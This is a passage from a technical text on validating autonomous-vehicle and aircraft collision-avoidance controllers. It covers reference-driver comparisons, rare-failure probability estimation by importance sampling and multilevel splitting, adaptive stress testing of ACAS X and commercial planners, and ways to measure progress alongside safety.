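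However, a car can follow these rules and still have a crash that a good driver would prevent. In the earlier cruise-control example, with both cars at 30 metres per second, the required gap of 36.6 metres assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared. If the lead car brakes at 8 instead, an ego vehicle braking at the required minimum of 2.5 hits it after about 3.6 seconds, at a relative speed of roughly 20 metres per second. The ego vehicle passes because it kept its distance and braked as required, but if it had also braked at 8, it would have stopped more than 30 metres short of the lead car.

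Changing the braking assumptions creates other problems. If the formula assumes that the lead car may brake at 8 m/s², the required gap rises to about 130 metres, and a car that waited for such a gap might never merge. If the formula also requires the ego vehicle to brake at 8 m/s², the gap falls to about 4 metres, but the car then has to brake that hard whenever the gap is too short.

The formula has a different weakness in cut-ins. When a car moves in just ahead of the ego vehicle, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe, so the formula requires only a sideways response. An ego vehicle that stays in its lane and never brakes therefore satisfies the formula.

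### Comparison with a reference driver

An engineer can run a reference driver, which is a model of a good human driver, in the same scenario as the controller. If the reference driver avoids the crash, there is a strong case for counting the controller's crash as a failure. Unlike the second search, the reference driver has to react to events as they happen, at least in principle.

Waymo's first reference driver, NIEON, represented a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger develops, and Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening that time. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. They say no real driver performs at NIEON's level, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury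 risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising action.

NIEON does have some hindsight. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, whereas a human driver would have to choose one. Partly for this reason, Waymo does not require its software to beat NIEON in every scenario. It compares the numbers of collisions and serious-injury events within groups of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. This is a sensible way to decide whether to release software, but a controller that crashes in a scenario NIEON handles can still pass if it does better elsewhere in the group. An engineer judging a single counterexample therefore has to compare the controller with NIEON on that run.

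In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more detailed model called ReD (Reference Driver), based on Schumann and colleagues' research. NIEON concentrates on when a driver reacts, while ReD also models which manoeuvre the driver chooses and how the driver adjusts it. The research model works as follows:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how fast it seems to grow.
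2. It samples possible paths for that vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic rules.
3. It adds up, over time, how badly it expects its current plan to turn out.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of scenario and tested it on a third, in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but a model used to judge controllers also has to drive competently. Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver, while the research model reproduces the mistakes of ordinary participants.

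In the oncoming-car scenario, the model's crash rate fell from 82.3% to 51.6% when Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans. If the original model were the benchmark, a controller could crash there without penalty, even though more computation would have prevented some of those crashes. The model also took about 1 second to respond by braking, even when the car in front was very close. If it took as long to react to a sudden obstacle, the obstacle 30 metres ahead in the stopping example would count as unavoidable by braking.

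A model that reacts faster does not always drive better. Without the third step, the model replanned continuously and avoided every collision in the harder version of the right-turn scenario. But when the oncoming car only partly entered the model's lane, the model usually stopped too early and could no longer steer out of the way.

### A real collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. The controller did well compared with Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, while the modelled driver would have hit the child at about 14.

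NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was drop-off time and there were children and double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

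Comparing the car with a reference driver that also starts at 17 mph doesn't test whether 17 mph was too fast. By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that slowing down a few seconds earlier can prevent a crash that is unavoidable once a child appears.

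Waymo says ReD can also model how a driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. A simulation that started earlier could therefore compare approach speeds as well as reactions. There is less evidence for this use, because Schumann and colleagues' main comparisons with human drivers all involve a sudden manoeuvre by another vehicle. They also say the model needs further work to represent how drivers notice a pedestrian moving into the road.

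### Scenarios with an escape built in

All these checks can take place after a search has found a crash. Zeng and colleagues' own method, published in November 2026, instead generates scenarios that already include a way out. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns a description, such as a lead vehicle braking hard, into an STL specification. Each clause names the vehicle it may change and the vehicles it may only observe. This is what Zeng and colleagues mean by "role-typed".
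2. A type checker looks for errors, such as a clause that lets the ego vehicle respond before the attack is observable. The language model has up to three rounds to correct them.
3. A solver takes an ordinary traffic scene and changes the attacker's motion as little as possible until it threatens an ego vehicle that does not react.
4. The solver fixes the attacker's motion and works out a response for the ego vehicle, which may begin 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable.
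5. A monitor checks the result against every clause.

Without the restriction on which vehicle each clause may change, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%, because the solver satisfied the ego vehicle's safety clauses by moving the attacker away.

Zeng and colleagues call a scenario avoidable if the ego vehicle can continue its original motion for the response time and then, within its physical limits, stay on the road without hitting anyone. Being struck from behind doesn't count as hitting someone. Judging programs that share no code with the specification check whether the scenario is avoidable and whether the attack was a real threat.

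The main test used 400 cases from two collections of driving scenes, nuScenes and CommonRoad, divided equally between cut-ins and braking lead vehicles. The judges found 284 of the results (71%) valid, compared with 57% for a conventional objective with hand-tuned weights. The monitor was stricter than the judges: it accepted 204 scenarios, 203 of which they considered valid, and rejected another 81 that they considered valid.

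These figures come from the method's own library of specifications. When language models drafted the specifications for a wider range of crash types, only 152 of 698 attempts were valid. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that the data could represent, but four of those 11 had only one.

The solver uses the attacker's whole path to compute the response, so the hindsight problem applies here too. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a check in which the ego vehicle keeps its original motion until the response time has passed, then brakes in its lane. Braking this way avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios and never required a deceleration of more than 2 metres per second squared.

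That is convincing evidence that the crashes were avoidable, but it also means the scenarios were mild. For the braking lead vehicles on nuScenes, the median required deceleration was 0.5. When Zeng and colleagues added a clause requiring a more severe threat, the median rose to 2.0 and the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100.

Even the mild attacks caused failures. The table shows how often three planners had an at-fault collision or left the drivable area, in about 100 scenes from each collection.

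| Scenes | Planner | Original scene | With the avoidable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1% | 8% |

Seven of the reactive planner's eight failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker in scenarios where the simple braking response would have worked. These failures are much clearer evidence against the controller than a raw collision rate. Some doubt remains because the judges checked an ego vehicle that followed its original path until the attack. A planner that drives differently from the start may be closer to the attacker or moving faster when the attack begins, so braking might not be enough. In that case, the planner's earlier driving may be at fault.

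The exception for being struck from behind makes sense when the ego vehicle brakes for a real threat. Waymo's collision count similarly excludes impacts to only the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary, although its count of serious-injury events includes them. A car that stops on a motorway for no reason and is hit from behind would pass both collision checks.

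## Estimating rare failures and finding the likeliest ones

Even an avoidable crash may be too unlikely to deserve much of a developer's time. One crash might happen only if a lorry brakes, accelerates and brakes again at exactly the wrong moments, while another might happen whenever a driver brakes slightly late. Both count as counterexamples in falsification. To compare how likely they are, an engineer needs a *disturbance model*, which assigns a probability p(x) to each sequence of disturbances x, such as the lorry's accelerations or the errors in the car's sensors.

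Given such a model, Corso and colleagues define two tasks besides falsification. As before, f(x) is the simulated run and ψ is the specification. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Failure-probability estimation* measures how often the controller fails when disturbances are as common as the model predicts:

P = the probability that f(x) ∉ ψ when x is drawn from p.

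A search for the lowest robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies its requirement, can show that the controller can fail, but not how it is most likely to fail or how often. Finding the most likely failure doesn't give the overall failure probability. Suppose the most likely crash on the slip road happens in one merge in 10 million, and 500 other kinds of crash each happen in one merge in 50 million. The car then crashes in about one merge in 100,000, and a developer who fixes only the most likely crash prevents only about 1% of crashes.

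### The price of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate P is to draw disturbances from the model, simulate them and count the failures. This is plain *Monte Carlo* sampling. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give its relative error after N runs:

relative error = √((1 − P) / (N·P)).

For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10%,

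N = (1 − P) / (0.1² × P) ≈ 1 / (0.01 × 0.000001) = 100 million runs.

That many runs produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 rare events typically varies by its square root, 10. At one second per run, the runs take just over three years on one computer, and each new version of the planner needs a new estimate.

### Sampling danger more often than it happens

*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. It draws x from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, and gives each run the weight

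w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The estimate of P is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose the lorry brakes hard in one merge in 1,000 and the car crashes in one in 1,000 of those, so P is one in a million. If the proposal makes the lorry brake hard in half of the runs, each hard-braking run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and one run in 2,000 ends in a crash. After 200,000 runs there are about 100 crashes. Their weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by the 200,000 runs gives an estimate of one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, but plain sampling would need 500 times as many runs to achieve it.

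A bad proposal can ruin the estimate without any sign of a problem. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million of the merges in which the lorry does not brake hard, so the true probability is about two in a million. An engineer interested in braking sets the proposal so that the lorry brakes hard in 999 runs out of 1,000. A crash without hard braking will almost certainly not occur in 200,000 runs. The estimate will then be about one in a million, half the true value, with a small spread that makes it look reliable. If such a crash did occur, its weight would be 999 and the estimate would jump to about 0.005, which is about 2,500 times too high.

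One common method builds the proposal distribution around the most likely way for the rare event to happen. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, warn that this can do much worse than plain sampling when two or more ways tie for most likely.

Long runs make the problem worse because the weights of the individual time steps multiply. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle 5% of the time, the proposal raises this to 50%, and a run has 40 time steps. Each miss multiplies the weight by 0.1 and each detection by 1.9. A typical run under the proposal has 20 misses and a weight of about 4 × 10^-15. A typical run at the real 5% rate has two misses and a weight of about 4 × 10^8, but the proposal produces such a run only about once in 1.4 billion tries.

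The *cross-entropy method* searches for a good proposal in stages. It simulates a batch of runs, keeps the least robust tenth or so, and adjusts the proposal to make runs like those more common. If the lorry's braking normally averages 1 metre per second squared and the worst tenth average 3, the next batch centres on 3. After the first batch, the method weights the kept runs by p/q to continue to give more weight to disturbances that are likely in reality. The adjustment minimises cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, which gives the method its name. The proposal may miss some important failures and settle on whichever kind appeared first.

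### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

*Multilevel splitting* keeps the original disturbance model and approaches the failure gradually. On the slip road, the levels could be successively smaller gaps between the car and the lorry, ending with a collision. The failure probability is then a product:

P = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₆,

where each factor is the probability of reaching a level for a run that has already reached the one before. Suppose all six factors are 0.1, so P is one in a million. With N independent runs at a level, the squared relative error of its factor is

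(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × N) = 9/N.

When these errors are small, they add up across levels, giving 54/N for the whole product. For a relative error of 10%, 54/N must equal 0.1² = 0.01, so each level needs 5,400 runs. The six levels need 32,400 runs in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

Levels of equal probability give the smallest error. If the probabilities of two levels must multiply to 0.01, for example, 0.1 and 0.1 give 9/N + 9/N = 18/N, while 0.5 and 0.02 give 1/N + 49/N = 50/N. Engineers usually can't tell in advance where to put the levels, so *adaptive* multilevel splitting sets them during the search. It sorts the current runs by score, discards a fixed number of the safest ones and uses the cut-off as the next level. Cérou and Guyader proved that, with enough runs, this is as precise as fixed levels in the best positions. They trace the basic technique to work on particle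 transmission in the 1950s.

Bréhier and colleagues found that discarding only one run at a time is most efficient. Their formula for computing effort, ignoring sorting time, gives about 20,500 runs for the one-in-a-million example. The calculation assumes that the algorithm can replace each discarded run with a new, independent one that has already passed the current level. In practice, it has to copy a surviving run and either simulate the rest of it again with new random disturbances or make small random changes to its inputs. The copies resemble each other, so they provide less information than independent runs.

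### A test on a motorway lane change

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, used robustness in signal temporal logic as the score for adaptive splitting. In each four-second run, their simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and has to change lane while two other vehicles merge. Only the car's perception is random. A statistical model, fitted to 65,500 records of a real lidar detector's output, determines when the car misses a vehicle and how far it misjudges a vehicle's position.

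Splitting began with 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. It replaced each discarded run by copying a surviving run up to the moment it first passed the new level, then simulating the rest with new perception errors. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with 250 plain runs, with importance sampling that used a proposal in which half of all vehicles went undetected, and with cross-entropy sampling in ten batches of 250. The reference values come from 100,000 plain runs. The table gives each estimate as violations per 100,000 runs.

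| Rule | Reference | Plain sampling | Fixed proposal | Cross-entropy | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front | 910 | 1,200 | 0.0014 | 0.71 | 880 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 200 | 0 | 0.0028 | almost 0 | 150 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 360 | 0 | 0.002 | almost 0 | 470 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The fixed proposal's estimate for the safe-distance rule was off by a factor of 650,000, for the reason given in the 40-time-step example. As cross-entropy sampling learned, it found more and more violations of the rule against holding up traffic, but its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy take this as a sign that the sampling had concentrated on a few unlikely failures.

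Splitting gave good estimates for three rules, but the comparison with plain sampling is not quite fair. If each stage discards 10% of the runs, splitting takes about 59 stages to reach a probability of 0.002, which adds some 1,500 partial runs to the original 250. Plain sampling with 1,700 runs would probably have found three or four cases of unnecessary braking. Plain sampling's estimate of zero for holding up traffic is also odd. The table lists five repetitions, and those 1,250 runs should have contained four or five violations, with about a 1% chance of none.

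On the rarest rule, splitting overestimated the probability about sevenfold. The reference estimate is based on only about five violations, but even at the top of its plausible range, about 12 per 100,000, the splitting estimate is three times too high. Under the ideal assumptions, 250 starting runs would give a relative error of about 20%. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that the method was sensitive to how many runs it discarded. On this rule, bad choices of that number often led to "extinction", where every remaining run has the same robustness and the algorithm has no basis for choosing which to keep. Flat scores can therefore stall splitting as well as falsifiers.

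An engineer would learn more from the 35 than from the zeros in the last row, even though the zeros are closer to the reference in absolute terms, because a zero gives no sign that the car can break the rule.

Some companies already use splitting. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods that also consulted practitioners, describes a version that learns a distribution of scenarios from traffic data, then changes scenarios at random to generate increasingly dangerous ones. The practitioners said they used similar techniques but found them limited for scenarios with many variables.

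### Rewarding likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a *Markov decision process*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the state is that of the whole simulation, including the controller. The action is the next disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. The reward is

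- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- minus the miss distance if the run ends without one,
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where x is the disturbance and s the current state.

The reward uses logarithms because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Maximising the sum therefore maximises the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another needs three with probability 0.1 each. The sums are −6.0 and −6.9, so the first crash scores higher, and it is 2.5 times as likely. With a large enough bonus for failure, any failure scores higher than any safe run, and once the agent has found a failure, it searches for likelier ones. The bonus is the same for a light scrape as for a severe crash.

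### Aircraft on collision courses

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

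The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or reset. Their tree search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain sampling found none in the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions came from distributions that favour conflicts and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause a failure.

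In several near-collisions, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond to the first instruction. By then, a pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. The clearest design problem appeared with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then followed identical climb rates, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it.

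Lee and colleagues report a likelihood for each encounter, such as 5.3 × 10^-18 for one of the altitude crossings. These likelihoods are probability densities, so this value does not mean that the encounter happens once in 2 × 10^17 flights. The likelihoods can be used to rank encounters under the same model, but the 5.8 × 10^-7 for a three-aircraft coordination failure can't be compared directly with the altitude crossing's value because the three-aircraft encounters started from a different distribution.

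### Where one system fails and another does not

Before replacing a controller, developers need to know whether the new one introduces new failures. *Differential* adaptive stress testing runs the old and new controllers in parallel simulations with the same seeds. The reward includes a bonus if the new controller fails and an equal penalty if the old one does. It is also higher when the miss distance is small in the new controller's simulation and large in the old one's, and when the disturbances in both are likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe the method in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* as one of the tools the FAA used to validate ACAS X.

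The researchers searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and kept the ten best flight paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 did. Paths from the same encounter tend to be similar, so the number of starting encounters is more informative. Ten encounters led to failures of ACAS X alone, and 22 led to failures of TCAS alone. This is weak evidence about which system is safer, because these counts depend on how easily the search finds each kind of failure.

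In one near-collision, TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the near-collision followed a third crossing. In the same encounter, ACAS X issued its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them. Some of the cases in which only ACAS X failed happened because it tends to alert later than TCAS. Alerting later reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

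### A pedestrian at a crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simple driving model that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour and ignores pedestrians until they step into the road. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning.

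| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting nearer the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | the pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting further away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | the car |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | a pedestrian |

Koren and colleagues' claim that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search holds for two scenarios, but in the one where the car was at fault it needed 43%. For these comparisons, they multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search found the car's fault after about 18,500 steps on average, compared with 0.8 million for deep learning.

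In the scenario where the car was at fault, it hit a pedestrian who kept walking, so the crash needed almost no disturbance. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car. Favouring likely disturbances does not by itself separate crashes caused by the controller from those caused by other people, and the researchers suggest restricting the search to crashes where the car is responsible.

The paper's claim that deep learning found likelier crashes is also doubtful. Its reward used −log(1 + M) instead of the log-probability, where M is roughly how many standard deviations a disturbance is from its mean. Under this reward, the penalty is 2.4 for a single disturbance of 10 standard deviations and 6.9 for ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation. Under the paper's Gaussian model, the penalty for each disturbance is M²/2, which reverses the ranking, with 50 for the single large disturbance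 and 5 for the ten small ones. Tree search scored worse largely because it left small sensor errors throughout the run, which are ordinary under a Gaussian model.

### Learning when to be dangerous

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned adversary with importance weights to estimate this rate. Their background vehicles drive normally most of the time and occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to learn when to do this, because almost no moment of normal driving affects whether a crash follows. Dense reinforcement learning removes those irrelevant moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together.

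Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. With that speed-up, the 100 million runs in the earlier example would fall to between 1,000 and 100,000. The weights keep the estimate unbiased with respect to the team's model of normal driving, which they built from recorded traffic.

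More recent work uses diffusion models, which can also generate adversarial traffic. The model in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) learns which sequences of observation errors cause collisions at a four-way intersection with one other vehicle. After training, it can generate failures for any starting situation, whereas a search has to begin again for each one.

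### A commercial truck planner

Most of these methods had their first driving tests on simple academic controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reported the first tests of adaptive stress testing and *diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) on a commercial planner, which drives trucks for Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. DiFS generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains its diffusion model on them and repeats the process.

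IDM, the standard car-following formula, crashed in 40.1% of plain random runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 such runs, which gives 95% confidence that its crash probability under this error model is below about 0.15%. The table shows what each method found after training.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a crash | Average log-likelihood of the errors | Computing cost per crash |
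|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 2 cents |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 52 cents |

The 94.6% is the success rate of a trained adversary, so it is not a failure rate for the truck, just as the 18% was not one for ACAS X. Neither method estimated how often the truck would crash.

Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failures, but its crashes were far less likely than those from DiFS. The comparison is only approximate, because a run that crashes early has fewer errors to add up. The gap is partly due to how the reward balances causing a crash against keeping the errors likely. In preliminary trials, a penalty of 10,000 for ending without a crash produced crashes in 96% of runs, with an average log-likelihood of −5,360. A penalty of 1,000 produced crashes in only 72%, but the average rose to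 −2,124. The adversary also added errors to the right that did nothing to cause the crash, and nearly all its crashes followed the same pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. Adaptive stress testing is the better choice for producing a crash with little computation, but DiFS is better for learning what plausible crashes look like.

DiFS found nine crashes. Warner and colleagues classify four as physically unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, and the other five as planner failures.

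The error model assumes that position errors are Gaussian and grow with distance, with a standard deviation along the road of 2 metres at 50 metres. It was not based on measurements of the truck's sensors. Warner and colleagues treat it as a limit that a sensor has to meet, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model draws each time step's error independently, whereas a real detector that misplaces a vehicle in one frame may well misplace it in the next. An error of at least two standard deviations to one particular side has a probability of about 2.3%. Ten such errors in a row have a probability of about 4 × 10^-17 if they are independent, but if one error persists for ten steps, the probability is still 2.3%. Warner and colleagues found that the crash required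 a sustained bias to the left, so their model could make this kind of failure look far less likely than it is.

### Probabilities from a model

Every probability in these methods depends on the disturbance model. If the model makes hard braking ten times too rare, importance sampling will also underestimate the probability of every crash that depends on hard braking by a factor of ten. Running more simulations reduces the spread of the estimates but doesn't correct this error. Small errors can also multiply over a sequence, so a model that overstates the probability of each disturbance by 20% overstates the probability of a sequence of ten by a factor of about six.

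The ACAS X results show how much the choice of model matters. Lee and colleagues cite FAA figures for the same version of the system on three large collections of simulated encounters. The probability of a near-collision was 0.017% on one, 0.036% on another and 1.9% on the third, a more than hundredfold range. Each figure is correct for its own mix of encounters. The comparison with TCAS was more stable, since ACAS X had the lower probability on all three, by 17% to 54%.

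A model can also leave out something that changes people's behaviour. The ACAS X simulator did not include the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic before the system tells them to manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues therefore think the sudden manoeuvres in some of their near-collisions are even rarer than the model predicts. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model of perception errors came from a real detector, but the traffic in their simulation followed a fixed script, so it did not react to the car.

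Rare-event methods reduce the number of simulations but not the amount of traffic data needed to build the model. If a crash depends on a manoeuvre that one lorry driver in a million makes, measuring that frequency to within 10% takes about 100 million recorded merges, by the same arithmetic as before. If the crash instead needs three things that each happen in one merge in 100, about 10,000 recorded merges are enough to measure each frequency to within 10%. The probability of all three happening together is one in a million only if they are independent. If drivers who follow too closely also tend to brake late, the true probability could be many times higher.

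Li and colleagues object that some studies report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes. Testing a failure probability of one in a million directly would take about as many real merges as plain sampling takes simulated ones. Developers can more easily check whether the model predicts how often more common events happen, such as hard braking or gaps of less than a second, but a model that gets those right may still be wrong about the combinations that cause crashes.

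## Measuring progress beside safety

A controller can lower its crash rate by driving better or by driving less, and a count of crashes does not distinguish the two. A test therefore also needs a *progress measure*, which records how far the car gets toward its destination or how quickly it arrives. Many of the obvious ways to combine this measure with safety still give a good score to a car that stands still.

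### A car that never moves

Suppose the driverless car stops at the end of the slip road and stays there. The specification for a one-minute run is "always keep clear of others":

G[0,60](distance to the nearest vehicle > 0)

If the lorries in the near lane pass 1.8 metres from the stationary car, a search that varies only their speeds and spacing will find a robustness of 1.8 metres in every run. An adversary could leave its lane and hit the car, but under most oracles the car would not be at fault. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of planners by the driverless-car company Motional, counts a collision only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it by slowing down. A stationary car cannot slow down, so it is never at fault under this rule.

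The rule makes sense in their simulator, where the other cars replay a recording and will run into the back of an ego vehicle that drives slightly slower than the original. Tomov and colleagues treat these rear collisions as a sign of poor progress rather than poor safety, so an oracle that discards them loses evidence of over-caution.

Tomov and colleagues also found a milder form of the problem in more than 7,000 scenarios from Las Vegas. Versions of their planner that relied on a learned driving policy tended to have fewer collisions but make less progress than versions that did not. The policy could observe only the vehicle directly ahead, and the researchers think it learned to hang back all the time because it could not anticipate a car cutting in from the side.

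### Freezing robots and needless alerts

Researchers found this fault early on in robots that move through crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010) called it the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause of freezing, which is that cautious predictions about each person add up. Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, and the planner's uncertainty about each person's sideways position grows by half a metre per second in both directions. After two seconds, each person could be anywhere in a strip 2 metres wide, and the two strips can fill the corridor.

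Better predictions of each person do not solve the problem. Two people walking side by side may leave no room for the robot on their present course but would probably move apart if it approached. A planner that does not model this cooperation waits for a gap that will open only when the robot moves. Merging into traffic often works the same way.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports later experiments in which a planner that modelled cooperation between people and the robot did about as well as human remote operators, at nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. Modelling other people better can therefore improve both safety and progress. *Frozone* (2020) measures how often a robot freezes, how often it reaches its goal and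 how much it gets in pedestrians' way. Its method made freezing rarer but could not eliminate it without help from the pedestrians.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so an over-cautious collision-avoidance system instead tells pilots to climb or descend unnecessarily. These alerts do not violate a requirement that forbids only near-collisions. ACAS X avoids some of them by alerting later than TCAS, which leaves pilots less time to respond.

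### Sudden stops and blocked roads

Robotaxis can be both unsafe and over-cautious on public roads. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, cites US workplace-safety data, obtained by the news site TechCrunch, showing at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their vehicles were still braking too hard at almost any speed in July 2026 when the software wrongly detected something on the road.

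Injuries caused by braking for an object that is not there are clearly the result of over-caution, but some of the others are harder to classify. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. That stop may well have been necessary, although the car might have stopped more gently if it had slowed earlier.

*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) reported that Texas would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight for driverless fleets, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anyone still satisfies the rule "always keep clear of others". It is over-cautious if it stopped because it failed to recognise a safe way past, but not if it had a mechanical fault. In either case, the delay could lead to a death that a collision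 count would not include.

### A pair of requirements

For the slip road, an engineer can add a second requirement to the first:

- **Keep clear:** G[0,60](distance to the nearest vehicle > 0)
- **Go when possible:** G[0,55](gap ≥ 10 → F[0,5](p > 0))

Here *gap* is the time in seconds until the next vehicle in the near lane would reach the car's position, and *p* is how far the car is past the lane line, in metres. The second formula requires the car to cross the line within five seconds whenever the gap is at least ten seconds. The outer window ends at 55 seconds so that every deadline falls inside the run.

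Ten seconds is a generous gap. Suppose the car is stationary, takes two seconds to react and then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. The next lorry, travelling at 25 metres per second, is 200 metres back when the car starts moving. The car reaches 25 metres per second after another 8.3 seconds, having covered 104 metres while the lorry has covered 208, so the lorry is still 96 metres behind.

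Without the condition about the gap, the second requirement would be only a deadline. A falsifier could then violate it immediately by filling the motorway with lorries, but this would not reveal a fault in the controller.

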